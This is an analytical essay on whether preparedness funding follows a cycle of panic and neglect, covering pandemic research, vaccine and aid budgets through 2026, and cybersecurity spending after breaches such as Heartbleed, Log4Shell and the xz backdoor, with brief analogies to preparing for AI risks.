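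Funding for coronavirus research rose after SARS, fell when the disease did not return, and rose again after 2012, when another coronavirus, MERS, began to spread from camels to people in the Middle East. The campaign group Public Citizen counted nearly $700 million in NIH spending on coronaviruses between SARS and early 2020, or about $40 million a year. Barnsley reports that worldwide funding fell in 2018 as memories of both diseases faded.

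Funders had moved on to other viruses. Worldwide research funding for Zika rose from $6 million in 2015 to $243 million in 2017, then dropped sharply. Ebola funding more than tripled between 2014 and 2015, then fell by about $125 million in each of the next two years. Together, the two viruses received about 80 percent of the funding for basic research on emerging diseases from 2014 to 2018. Barnsley calls this refighting the last war, though he grants that it did produce an Ebola vaccine.

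One important piece of coronavirus research from these years addressed a problem in vaccine design. A coronavirus uses its spike protein to enter a cell, and the spike changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell's surface. The best antibodies recognize the spike before it changes. But a spike made in a laboratory tends to change too early, and a vaccine made from it trains the immune system to recognize the wrong shape.

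Barney Graham at the NIH and Jason McLellan, then at Dartmouth, had met the same difficulty with RSV, a common childhood virus, and solved it by altering the protein so that it kept its shape. They then worked on MERS with Andrew Ward's group at the Scripps Research Institute. They replaced two amino acids near a hinge in the spike with proline, a stiffer amino acid, which locked the spike in its early shape. Cells produced far more of the locked version, and mice given it made stronger antibodies. The same change worked on the SARS spike, and they published the results in 2017. When Chinese scientists posted the genome of a new coronavirus in January 2020, the NIH and the company Moderna settled on a vaccine design with the two prolines in about two days. The first volunteer got a dose on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech used the same change in their vaccine.

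A skeptic can fairly call this luck, because Graham's laboratory belonged to a center that the NIH had founded to look for an HIV vaccine, and its regular budget did not depend on MERS staying in the news. But that steady funding is also a reason for hope. A finding about the shape of a protein does not expire as a mask does, so research that continued at a modest level through the quiet years was as useful in 2020 as when it first appeared. The Houston vaccine, by contrast, needed a final round of funding and never got it.

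### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a businessman came home to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS and visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The outbreak infected 186 people, killed 38 and sent more than 16,000 into quarantine. For weeks the government would not name the hospitals with cases, and the public was furious.

The government responded that summer by amending the law to let health officials use phone locations, card payments and camera footage to trace an infected person's movements, and to require them to tell the public where patients had been. It also raised the rank of the head of its disease control agency and hired more outbreak investigators. In 2016 it created a fast route for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency, because MERS testing had been too slow.

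All of this was still in place more than four years later, after three years under a different president. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases of the new coronavirus, officials called test makers to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and promised them quick approval. They approved the first test a week later. By the middle of March, the country had tested about a quarter of a million people.

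South Korea's rule letting companies sell a test in an emergency is the clearest lasting gain of the period. It cost little and needs no yearly budget, so a finance ministry has nothing to cut. The parts of the reform that did need money went worse. The government had promised several regional hospitals for infectious diseases, but by the start of 2020 it had chosen a site for only one and opened none. South Korea also had strong test manufacturers and a national health insurer, so another country that copied the law might not get the same result. The tracing powers also lasted, but they were controversial because they exposed patients' private lives, a harm that budget figures don't include.

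### A coalition for vaccines

The most important institution to come out of the Ebola epidemic was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases for which companies have no market. In July 2015, with the epidemic nearly over, three vaccine experts proposed a $2 billion global fund for this purpose in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They cited Ebola, for which researchers had promising vaccines years before 2014 but no one to pay for testing them. CEPI launched at Davos in January 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, and aimed to raise $1 billion for its first five years. Germany and Japan were also the two countries that had kept supporting the World Bank's insurance fund.

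CEPI raised this money after the panic, backed by multi-year commitments, for diseases that most voters had never heard of. It began with MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah virus. Barnsley finds that CEPI's first grants in 2018 drove a 30 percent rise in funding for Lassa while money for lesser-known germs was otherwise falling. That year CEPI also agreed to support a MERS vaccine at Oxford University, built on a harmless carrier virus that Oxford used again for its COVID-19 vaccine.

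CEPI's planned budget of $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, was small for the job, while one of the researchers behind the Brookings essay put the worldwide shortfall in pandemic preparedness funding at $3.4 billion a year. But CEPI broke the pattern Barnsley describes, in which money goes to whichever virus is in the news.

### The warning of 2019

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up a year earlier, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was not ready. An article in Project Syndicate the following month cited the warning and blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect". It pointed out that no government had fully funded or carried out the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks. Most countries could reach an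 acceptable level of preparedness for $1 or $2 per person a year.

The board was right about readiness, but whether a cycle explains it depends on which funding is considered. US appropriations for outbreaks abroad followed something close to a pure cycle, softened a little by what Congress did for 2020. The federal total looks much more like a ratchet, with one large lasting increase after the anthrax letters and a smaller one after avian flu. Swine flu, Ebola and Zika added almost nothing permanent to the regular budget. Fear of terrorism may have lasted longer than fear of any virus, which would make 2001 a poor test of what happens when alarm fades, but while that may explain the first few years of sustained funding, it seems unlikely to explain the funding still in place in 2012.

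The first premise is therefore too strong. Spending did follow alarm, but the biggest increase lasted more than a decade, mostly in research and in drugs for the stockpile. It gradually shrank in health departments and hospitals, where a pandemic would do its damage first. An extra year in the mid-2010s would have brought about $13 billion of federal health security spending, whether or not the public was frightened, but the hospital program would probably have ended that year slightly weaker than it began.

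## Pandemic preparedness funding during and after COVID-19

The official death toll of COVID-19 is about seven million, and estimates of excess deaths reach 28 million (Cullinan, 2026, *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*). If any outbreak could permanently raise preparedness spending, it should have been this one.

The International Monetary Fund counted $16.9 trillion in pandemic spending, tax relief, loans and guarantees worldwide by the autumn of 2021. The US Congress alone approved about $4.6 trillion in relief. Nearly all of this went to the immediate response, keeping households, employers and hospitals going. A little went to things that could outlast the emergency, such as the $7.66 billion that the American Rescue Plan of March 2021 set aside for public health workers.

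### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine ready by January 2021. A vaccine company normally runs small safety trials, then large ones, and pays for mass production only when it is fairly sure the product works, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed had companies overlap their trials and start manufacturing before the results were in. Taxpayers took on much of the risk of ending up with useless doses.

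Warp Speed backed six vaccines of three types, so that it could still succeed if one failed. Moderna got about $955 million for development and a $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money but had an order worth $1.95 billion if regulators authorized its vaccine. Regulators authorized both vaccines in December, seven months after the program began. The program fell far short of its target, with about 64 million doses released by the end of January, but vaccines had usually taken years to develop.

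By the autumn of 2020, Operation Warp Speed's budget was about $18 billion, more than the entire federal government had been spending on health security each year. A year gained during a real panic can therefore be worth many ordinary years, at least when officials know what to buy. Warp Speed officials knew because of earlier research on coronavirus spike proteins, which more funding in 2020 could not have replaced.

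### What Congress did with the preparedness plans

President Biden proposed $30 billion over four years for pandemic preparedness in March 2021, as part of a jobs plan. In September his science adviser, Eric Lander, presented a fuller program costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years and compared it to the Apollo missions. About $24 billion was for vaccines, with the goal of designing, testing and reviewing a vaccine within 100 days of discovering a new threat.

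The White House wanted Congress to start with $15 billion in the large social spending bill then under negotiation. The version the House passed in November included about $3 billion for pandemic preparedness and another $7 billion for public health departments. The Senate never passed that bill. Its much smaller successor, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, included no money for pandemic preparedness.

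When the House settled on $3 billion, COVID-19 was still killing about a thousand Americans a day, and the Omicron wave that winter killed more than two thousand a day. In the usual account, neglect begins after news coverage fades, but money for preventing the next disease evidently isn't guaranteed even while people are alarmed about the current one. Preparedness seems to have lost out to child care, clean energy and the other priorities in a bill that Democrats had to cut roughly in half to satisfy their most reluctant senators.

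Biden's March 2022 budget requested even more, $88.2 billion over five years, including $81.7 billion for HHS, but Congress did not provide it. That month, congressional leaders dropped $15.6 billion for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments from a spending bill after House members objected to taking part of it from their own states' unspent relief money. A $10 billion replacement then stalled in the Senate in a fight over border policy.

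The regular yearly budget did better. These are the main federal preparedness lines in the last budget passed before the pandemic and in the budget for 2024, in millions of dollars:

| Program | 2020 | 2024 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, which funds new drugs and vaccines for emergencies | 562 | 1,015 | +49% |
| National stockpile | 705 | 980 | +15% |
| Project BioShield | 735 | 825 | −7% |
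| CDC emergency grants to states and cities | 675 | 735 | −10% |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | 276 | 305 | −8% |
| CDC grants for public health infrastructure | none | 350 | new |
| Total | 2,953 | 4,210 | +18% |

This is a weak ratchet. The lasting increase after inflation was roughly $640 million a year, about 4% of Biden's request for preparedness funding at HHS, which averaged about $16 billion a year. Hospital funding again fell after inflation. Health departments' older emergency grants did too, but new infrastructure grants more than made up for the loss.

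Funding to help other countries catch outbreaks early grew much faster. USAID's budget for this rose from $100 million in 2020 to $700 million in 2024.

In December 2022 Congress also created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. Its predecessor, which Bolton had eliminated through a merger in 2018, existed only because a president wanted it, so establishing the new office in law seemed like a sensible fix.

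### The cuts of 2025

In March 2025 HHS moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments and other groups. The department said it would no longer waste money "responding to a nonexistent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago", a clear example of the neglect half of the cycle. Some of the money was for COVID-19 testing and vaccination, but health departments had also been using it to run laboratories and track other diseases. The health department in Lubbock, Texas, learned it was losing grants while fighting a measles outbreak. A federal judge blocked the cancellations in the states that sued.

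The changes to vaccine contracts had a different cause. In May 2025 HHS canceled awards to Moderna, worth up to $766 million, for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza. In August it began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's and Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccines. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections. His department had announced $500 million for vaccines made from whole killed viruses, an older method.

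Many vaccine scientists thought this was a serious mistake, since mRNA vaccines are much faster to redesign and produce. CEPI kept one project going by agreeing to put up to $54 million into the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. Kennedy's department was still interested in pandemics, but it had turned against a particular tool that had become politically divisive during the last one. The panic-neglect cycle leaves out this kind of backlash, which could also affect AI. A hurried and unpopular response to a scare might leave some defenses with less support than they had before it.

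The new White House pandemic office, which Congress had required, didn't last in practice either. Gerald Parker, who led the White House's biosecurity work, resigned in July 2025, and the administration left the office largely unstaffed.

The administration also dissolved USAID and took the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO). Other rich countries were cutting aid too. According to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's 2025 estimates, worldwide health aid fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to about $39 billion in 2025. Part of that drop came from the end of COVID-19 aid, but total aid fell by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025 alone.

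Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* that by November 2026 experts expected development banks to become the main outside funders of national health systems. Much of that money will have to be repaid, unlike grants. A loan seems a poor way to fund disease surveillance, because the borrowing country bears the whole cost while its neighbors share the benefit.

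### The Pandemic Fund and the pandemic agreement

*Breaking the “cycle of panic and neglect”* (Hemm and Johnson, 2021), published in July 2021, listed dozens of new commitments that donors had made at the height of the alarm. It also counted at least 11 panels and commissions that had published 16 reports on pandemic preparedness since 2009. One of the commitments was a European Union plan to keep factories ready to make 500 to 700 million vaccine doses a year. In 2023 the EU signed contracts for 325 million, at up to €160 million a year. That is about half of the plan, but the money pays for readiness in years without a pandemic, which governments rarely fund.

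CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion in March 2022 and got initial pledges of about $1.5 billion.

That month WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness would cost $31.1 billion a year worldwide, including $26.4 billion for low- and middle-income countries and the rest for international work such as global surveillance. After allowing for what governments and existing aid could cover, they found a gap of about $10.5 billion a year in outside financing. The World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund that November to help fill it.

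The fund began with roughly $2 billion from its first donors. By the end of 2024 it had awarded $885 million in grants to projects in 75 countries, about 4 percent of what the gap would have totaled over those two years. The countries had received less than $885 million because payments lag behind awards. The fund says its grants attracted another $6 billion from governments and development banks, but some of that money might have gone to the same projects anyway.

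The Pandemic Fund looks better when compared with earlier aid. Estimates published in Think Global Health put donor funding for pandemic preparedness at $6.5 billion between 1990 and 2021, or about $200 million a year and less than 1% of health aid. The Pandemic Fund's awards alone were about twice that per year. If donors did not move the money from other preparedness programs, this is another case of funding staying slightly above its earlier level.

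A panel set up by the G20 had recommended that donors give an extra $75 billion over five years, or $15 billion a year. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration that again put the yearly funding gap at $15 billion. The vote was 153 to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). A civil society alliance welcomed the declaration but complained that it has "few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments".

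Treaty negotiations have also been slow, but they continue. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025 but left its hardest part to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs in return for access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new one.

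In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a germ with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases would take part. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw "no reason for Parties to rush". They may have been right, since a badly drafted system could discourage countries from sharing samples at all. Still, their position is strange six years after COVID-19 began and during a large Ebola outbreak.

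At the World Health Summit in October 2026, some health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a matter of national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The executives would gain from the contracts, but American experience after the anthrax letters suggests they are right that preparedness funding lasts longer when it is part of a security budget.

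### Ebola in 2026

Laboratories confirmed a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 15 May 2026. By 25 July it had caused 3,200 reported cases and 1,405 deaths, making it the third largest on record. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola with no available vaccine or treatment.

Response money moved quickly. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) compares the American response with those of 2014 and 2018:

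| | 2014, West Africa | 2018, Congo | 2026, Congo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early US money | $21 million in about six months | $98 million in eleven months | $375 million pledged in about five weeks |
| Emergency request to Congress | $6.2 billion | none | $1.4 billion |
| CDC opens its emergency center | after 110 days | after ten months | after 2 days |
| Vaccine trials begin | after about eleven months | vaccine already available | after about two months |

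By 5 August the State Department had announced more than $512 million, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Ebola Response Update* (2026). That was about three times what the United States had spent on all its health programs in Congo in fiscal 2025. The White House asked for its $1.4 billion in June, but Congress had not approved it by late July. Other donors were slow to pay, and in mid-June less than a tenth of the pledges had arrived, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026).

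Earlier preparation probably helped vaccine trials start quickly. Researchers already had vaccines against a related species of Ebola, which they could test for cross-protection, and CEPI received $50 million from the United States for a Bundibugyo vaccine. Neither those earlier vaccines nor CEPI existed in early 2014.

Neglect may have done the most damage to detection. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation* cites testimony that USAID staff had orders in 2025 to give less priority to Ebola and to disease surveillance generally. Aid groups that depended on the agency laid off community health workers, who are often the first to notice deaths in a village. *The New York Times* reported that closing USAID had probably delayed the discovery of the Ebola outbreak.

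But Think Global Health's *Comparing Ebola Outbreak Responses and Restoring USAID Data* (2026) notes that other critics blame WHO for sharing the first notification too slowly. The outbreak also began in a conflict zone, where it could have spread unseen even with better funding. The lost health workers are better evidence of neglect than the 99 percent drop in spending reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Ebola Spending Plunged 99% in Five Years Since Last Outbreak* (2026), since that drop may mostly reflect the end of the last response.

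There is little sign yet that the outbreak has raised regular preparedness spending. American health funding in Congo is still set to decline over time under an agreement the two countries signed in February, three months before the outbreak. The American public was not demanding more spending either. In a late June poll by KFF (2026), about four in ten adults had no opinion on whether the government was doing enough about Ebola. Forty percent thought the country was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, up from 26 percent in January 2025. Nearly all of that shift came from Democrats and independents, while Republicans had become more confident.

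### Whether lower spending is neglect

All of these comparisons assume that the official estimates of need are roughly right, which the REPPARE project at the University of Leeds disputes. Its report *Rational Policy Over Panic* (2024) examined the evidence behind statements by WHO, the World Bank and the G20 panel that pandemics are becoming more frequent, and found that the cited sources often didn't support them. Recorded outbreaks did increase for decades, but so did the ability to detect them. An illness that a rural clinic would once have recorded as a fever can now appear in a database as an outbreak of a named virus.

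The project also examined the cost estimates. It found the methods hard to check and complained that officials had not weighed preparedness against other uses of the money. Malaria is an obvious alternative. It killed about 643,000 people in 2019, and the researchers in Think Global Health, who want more spending on preparedness, report that malaria aid fell by 3.5 percent between 2018–2019 and 2020–2021. If the official figures exaggerate the risk, a government that declines to pay them may just be setting sensible priorities. (The Brownstone Institute, a prominent opponent of lockdowns, has funded REPPARE. That is a reason to check its work, but the argument about detection is a good one.)

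Preparedness can be worth paying for even if the risk of pandemics is not rising. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021, Marani and colleagues used four centuries of records of large epidemics, which people noticed even without modern tests. They estimated the chance of living through a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at about 38 percent, or about 0.6 percent a year over a 75-year life. Think Global Health cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so the expected American loss would be about $100 billion a year. Spending $31 billion a year worldwide would then pay for itself if it prevented a third of that loss, even without counting losses in other countries.

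The weakest part of that calculation is the assumption that preparedness spending would prevent a third of the losses, or any particular share. Some of the $16 trillion came from how people and governments reacted to the virus, and better surveillance might not have changed their reactions. On the other hand, the historical record contains almost no evidence about engineered pandemics, so it cannot show that the risk from them is low.

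### The country that ranked first

In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partner organizations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans, a larger share of the population than in most other rich countries. Such a poor outcome in the top-ranked country raises the question of what preparedness funding achieves.

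The index did contain some warning signs, as the United States ranked 175th on access to health care and the average score for all countries was only about 40. Its makers also point out that it measures a country's capabilities, which political leaders may or may not use.

Another reply is that death counts can make poor countries, which tend to score low on preparedness, look misleadingly successful, because they have younger populations and miss more of their COVID-19 deaths. Ledesma and colleagues, writing in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparisons, which found no meaningful connection between preparedness measures and outcomes, but those comparisons looked at infections and the share of infected people who died. Even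 if the 2023 finding holds for the average country, it does not explain the outcome in the United States.

A commission organized by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet* offers a partial explanation. After studying 20 countries, it concluded in September 2026 that many had relied on technical plans that left millions of people exposed. In some of its examples, reported by Cullinan, people in crowded apartments could not isolate, Indonesians without a national ID number could not get vaccinated, and fear of immigration enforcement kept some workers in the United States away from basic care. Countries with universal health coverage, social protection and trusted institutions did better, among them New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan. Case studies can't establish how much each factor mattered, but preparedness budgets don't cover most of them.

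This objection is much stronger against vaccines, which only work if people are willing to take them, than against filters in schools or checks on who is ordering dangerous DNA, which work even if people distrust the health department. Drugs and vaccines got the largest share of the new money after 2020.

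## Cybersecurity investment after major breaches

Cyberattacks are constant, whereas epidemics come years apart, with little in between to remind people of the danger. If preparedness spending fades because people forget, funding for cybersecurity should fade less than funding for pandemic preparedness.

Worldwide spending on security products and services grew from about $101 billion in 2017 to $213 billion in 2025, according to Gartner, a market research company. The rate of growth, however, seems to rise and fall with the news. In yearly surveys by IANS Research and Artico Search, companies' security budgets grew 17 percent in 2022, soon after several famous attacks, and only 4 percent in 2025.

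Most of this money protects whoever spends it. Much less goes to software that everyone shares, or to the public agencies that help towns and utilities defend themselves, and that funding has been far less steady.

### What a company has reason to spend

The standard model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let v be the chance that an attack on a company succeeds, and L the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody tries one. If the company spends z on extra security, the chance of success falls from v to S(z, v), and each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The company's expected gain is

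[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

A firm does best by spending on security until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of functions relating security spending to the probability of a breach, Gordon and Loeb show that the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without that spending, and usually much less.

Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance this year of a breach that would cost it $5 million, close to the worldwide average of $4.99 million that IBM (2026) reports. Its expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that spending $250,000 on security would halve the chance of a breach, $500,000 would cut it to a third of its original level, and $750,000 to a quarter. The company should then spend $250,000 and accept a 10 percent chance of a breach, because the next $250,000 would reduce its expected loss by only about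 $167,000.

The company's calculation leaves out losses to customers, suppliers and others. If their expected losses come to another $3 million, the best level of security spending for everyone combined is $750,000, three times what the company has reason to spend. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this rational underinvestment. The Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024) models a market in which clients cannot see how much a firm spends on security, so a firm has trouble winning business by spending more. In that model, a regulator can correct the shortfall by requiring minimum spending or by making firms bear their clients' losses.

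A company can underinvest every year without forgetting the danger, and an extra year would not change its calculation. For one family of functions relating security spending to the probability of a breach, Gordon and Loeb find that a company should spend little or nothing on its most vulnerable systems, because making them safe would cost more than it saved. This may be true of some old hospital networks.

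A breach should raise spending only if the company learns something from it. If the company in the example concludes that its chance of a breach was really 40 percent, the best amount rises to about $457,000 and should stay there until the risk falls. A later drop in spending may therefore be a sign of neglect, but it isn't always. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in bursts, where one attack makes others more likely for a while. In that case, spending should rise after an attack and fall partway when the burst ends.

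The 37 percent ceiling doesn't always hold, since other mathematicians have constructed cases in which it is worth spending up to the whole expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also say their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, the main concerns of people who want time to prepare for dangerous AI.

### What companies do after a breach

Job advertisements are one measure of how companies react to breaches. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,435 American organizations that had suffered a breach with about 87,600 that had not. In the six months after the news came out, breached organizations were 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a security job in a given month. The effect was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 in the next three. Breached firms were also 2.1 points more likely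 to advertise for lawyers or publicists. All the extra hiring came to only about $62,000 a year in wages for an average breached firm.

When a breach drew heavy press coverage and many online searches, companies shifted their hiring toward security staff. This supports the idea that security spending rises in response to public alarm, but a six-month window is too short to show whether the new jobs lasted.

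Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, followed companies for longer. They took 102 American organizations that had disclosed ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, in 2019 or 2020. They paired each with an organization of similar size in the same industry and used a commercial database to see which security products each organization had in 2018 and 2022.

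| Average per organization | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions covered, of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core product types, of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Security products in total | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

The functions range from knowing what equipment an organization has to recovering after an attack. The victims began with about the same protection as the others and ended with broader protection, though the difference in the total number of products could be due to chance. The second measurement came at least two years after most of the attacks, so this is decent evidence of a lasting gain, but an organization can own a product without anyone reading its warnings.

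*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites similar evidence from American municipalities. Jensen and Paine found that a municipality's IT spending rose over the two years after a cyberattack, while the interest rates on its bonds gradually fell, perhaps because lenders thought the extra spending had made it safer.

A breach can also make managers cautious. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment* that breached firms spent more intensively on IT but cut back on new IT investments. Replacing an old system is a new investment, so a breach could delay the kind of hardening that lasts longest.

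Many breached organizations do not plan to spend more on security. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that 64 percent intended to, compared with 51, 63 and 49 percent in IBM's three previous yearly reports. Of those resurveyed in May 2026, after learning what the newest AI models could do, 85 percent planned an increase. IBM sells security services, and the planned increases may not happen, but the difference suggests that a frightening forecast can motivate managers at least as much as an actual breach.

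The timing of security spending matters. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied 2,386 American healthcare organizations between 2005 and 2009. They estimated how investments made before a breach (proactive) and after one (reactive) changed the risk of a later breach. In the version of their analysis that used estimated dollar costs, each unit of proactive spending lowered the risk by about 4 percent, while reactive spending had no detectable effect.

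This may exaggerate the value of acting early. A hospital that buys protection before a breach is probably better run in other ways, and one that has just had a breach may have deeper problems than new software can fix. Kwon and Johnson adjust for some of these differences, but no such adjustment is complete. Johnson concludes in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* that hospitals should stop "chasing the past". If that is right, a year gained by slowing AI would be worth more to hospitals that used it to prepare than to those that waited for the first AI-enabled attack, even if both eventually spent the same amount.

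### Laws that make companies confess

In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when hackers may have taken their data, and every other state eventually copied it. The law was supposed to make companies afraid of losing customers, so that they would invest in security before they had a breach to disclose.

The fear seems to have been weak. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used archived copies of company websites to see which version of web server software 213,810 companies were running. Older versions have known flaws, and companies that used them were more likely to suffer a breach. California's disclosure law led companies based there to run software 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of a week or two.

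In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) found that an American retailer with 302 stores lost no revenue after disclosing a breach. One retailer is too few to generalize from, but companies have less to fear from disclosing a breach if their customers keep shopping.

Researchers disagree about whether the laws reduced breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches* (2023) compares states before and after they passed the laws and finds no fall in the number or size of breaches. Another study, which also relied on states adopting the laws at different times, found fewer breaches and more appointments of executives with IT expertise. Both studies cover only breaches that became known, and a disclosure law changes how many do.

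The details of a breach notification law can matter more than the shame of reporting a breach. Murciano-Goroff cites work by Miller and Tucker showing that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states where the law excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted files. But a hospital can meet a requirement without getting much safer. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that how much hospitals benefit from security technology depends on whether they adopt it in substance or only symbolically. Kwon and Johnson likewise found that proactive spending helped less where hospitals were under outside pressure.

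### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Companies build much of their software from free open-source components that volunteers often maintain. Securing these components is the part of computer security most like global disease surveillance, because each user can leave the others to pay for it.

In early 2014 OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. That April researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the feature that checks whether another computer is still connected. One computer sends a short message, and the other sends it back. An attacker could send a single letter but claim to have sent 64,000, and the server would return the rest from its memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys.

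Within three weeks the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, had pledges of $3.9 million over three years from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Its uses of the money included hiring full-time OpenSSL developers and funding a security audit. James Walden, a computer scientist who studied the project's records in 2020, reported that by the end of 2016 developers were making three times as many changes a month, had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and had made the code much simpler. The improved code was still in use in 2020, long after Heartbleed had left the news.

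The money did not protect the rest of the shared software. In December 2021 a flaw called Log4Shell became public in Log4j, a component that records what a program does. If a recorded message contained a certain kind of instruction, Log4j would fetch code from an address in the message and run it. An attacker could take over some servers by typing the instruction into a login form or a game's chat box. Volunteers maintained Log4j too, and it was inside so many products that large companies spent weeks finding their copies.

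In May 2022, after two meetings with the White House, the Linux Foundation and its security group presented a ten-part plan that would cost about $150 million over two years. It included faster patching, safer programming languages and yearly outside reviews of up to 200 of the most important components. The yearly cost of $75 million would have been about 0.04 percent of world spending on security products and services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three other companies pledged a little over $30 million.

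How much of the $30 million arrived is unclear, because companies gave partly in staff time and through separate projects. The useful work that followed included a free service, opened for general use that October, that lets users check who produced a piece of software. A project called Alpha-Omega also paid for security work at the foundations behind Python, Rust and Node.js. But neither the other $120 million nor reviews on the proposed scale came on the plan's schedule.

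More money for maintainers would not have solved the whole problem, because users also have to install the patches. A federal review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. Two years after the disclosure, about a quarter of new Log4j downloads were still versions with known serious flaws, although a safe version was free.

The next scare came in March 2024, when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years contributing helpful code to xz, while other accounts, probably belonging to the same attackers, pressed its tired, unpaid sole maintainer to share control. Jia Tan then hid the backdoor, which would have let the attackers into a huge number of servers. Freund discovered it before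 it had spread widely, after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long.

The xz backdoor is a good example of a warning shot because it harmed almost nobody. It led to many articles about overworked volunteers but little new funding. One new funding source that year was a GitHub program, announced in November, that offered $1.25 million to 125 projects, or $10,000 each. Around the same time, a Tidelift survey found that 60 percent of maintainers were still unpaid.

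Over the decade, funding for shared software rose from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. The increases lasted, but they were small, and each came too late for the component that had just failed. Barnsley's complaint that research money chases the latest virus applies here too. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022, instead pays for routine upkeep from a public budget. By late 2024 it had put more than €23 million into about 60 projects, including Log4j. The xz project lacked regular upkeep, though even a funded maintainer might not have seen through Jia Tan.

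### Washington after three breaches

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen government personnel files on about 22 million people, including forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, drug use and foreign contacts. The White House gave agencies thirty days to fix their worst weaknesses. In that time, the share of civilian agency users who logged in with a smart card or something equally strong rose from 42 to 72 percent. A presidential directive had called for such cards in 2004, but agencies adopted them much faster once the breach had caused alarm and the White House had set a deadline.

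President Obama asked in February 2016 for a $3.1 billion fund to replace the old systems. Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund at the end of 2017, gave it $100 million for 2018, and then added $25 million a year.

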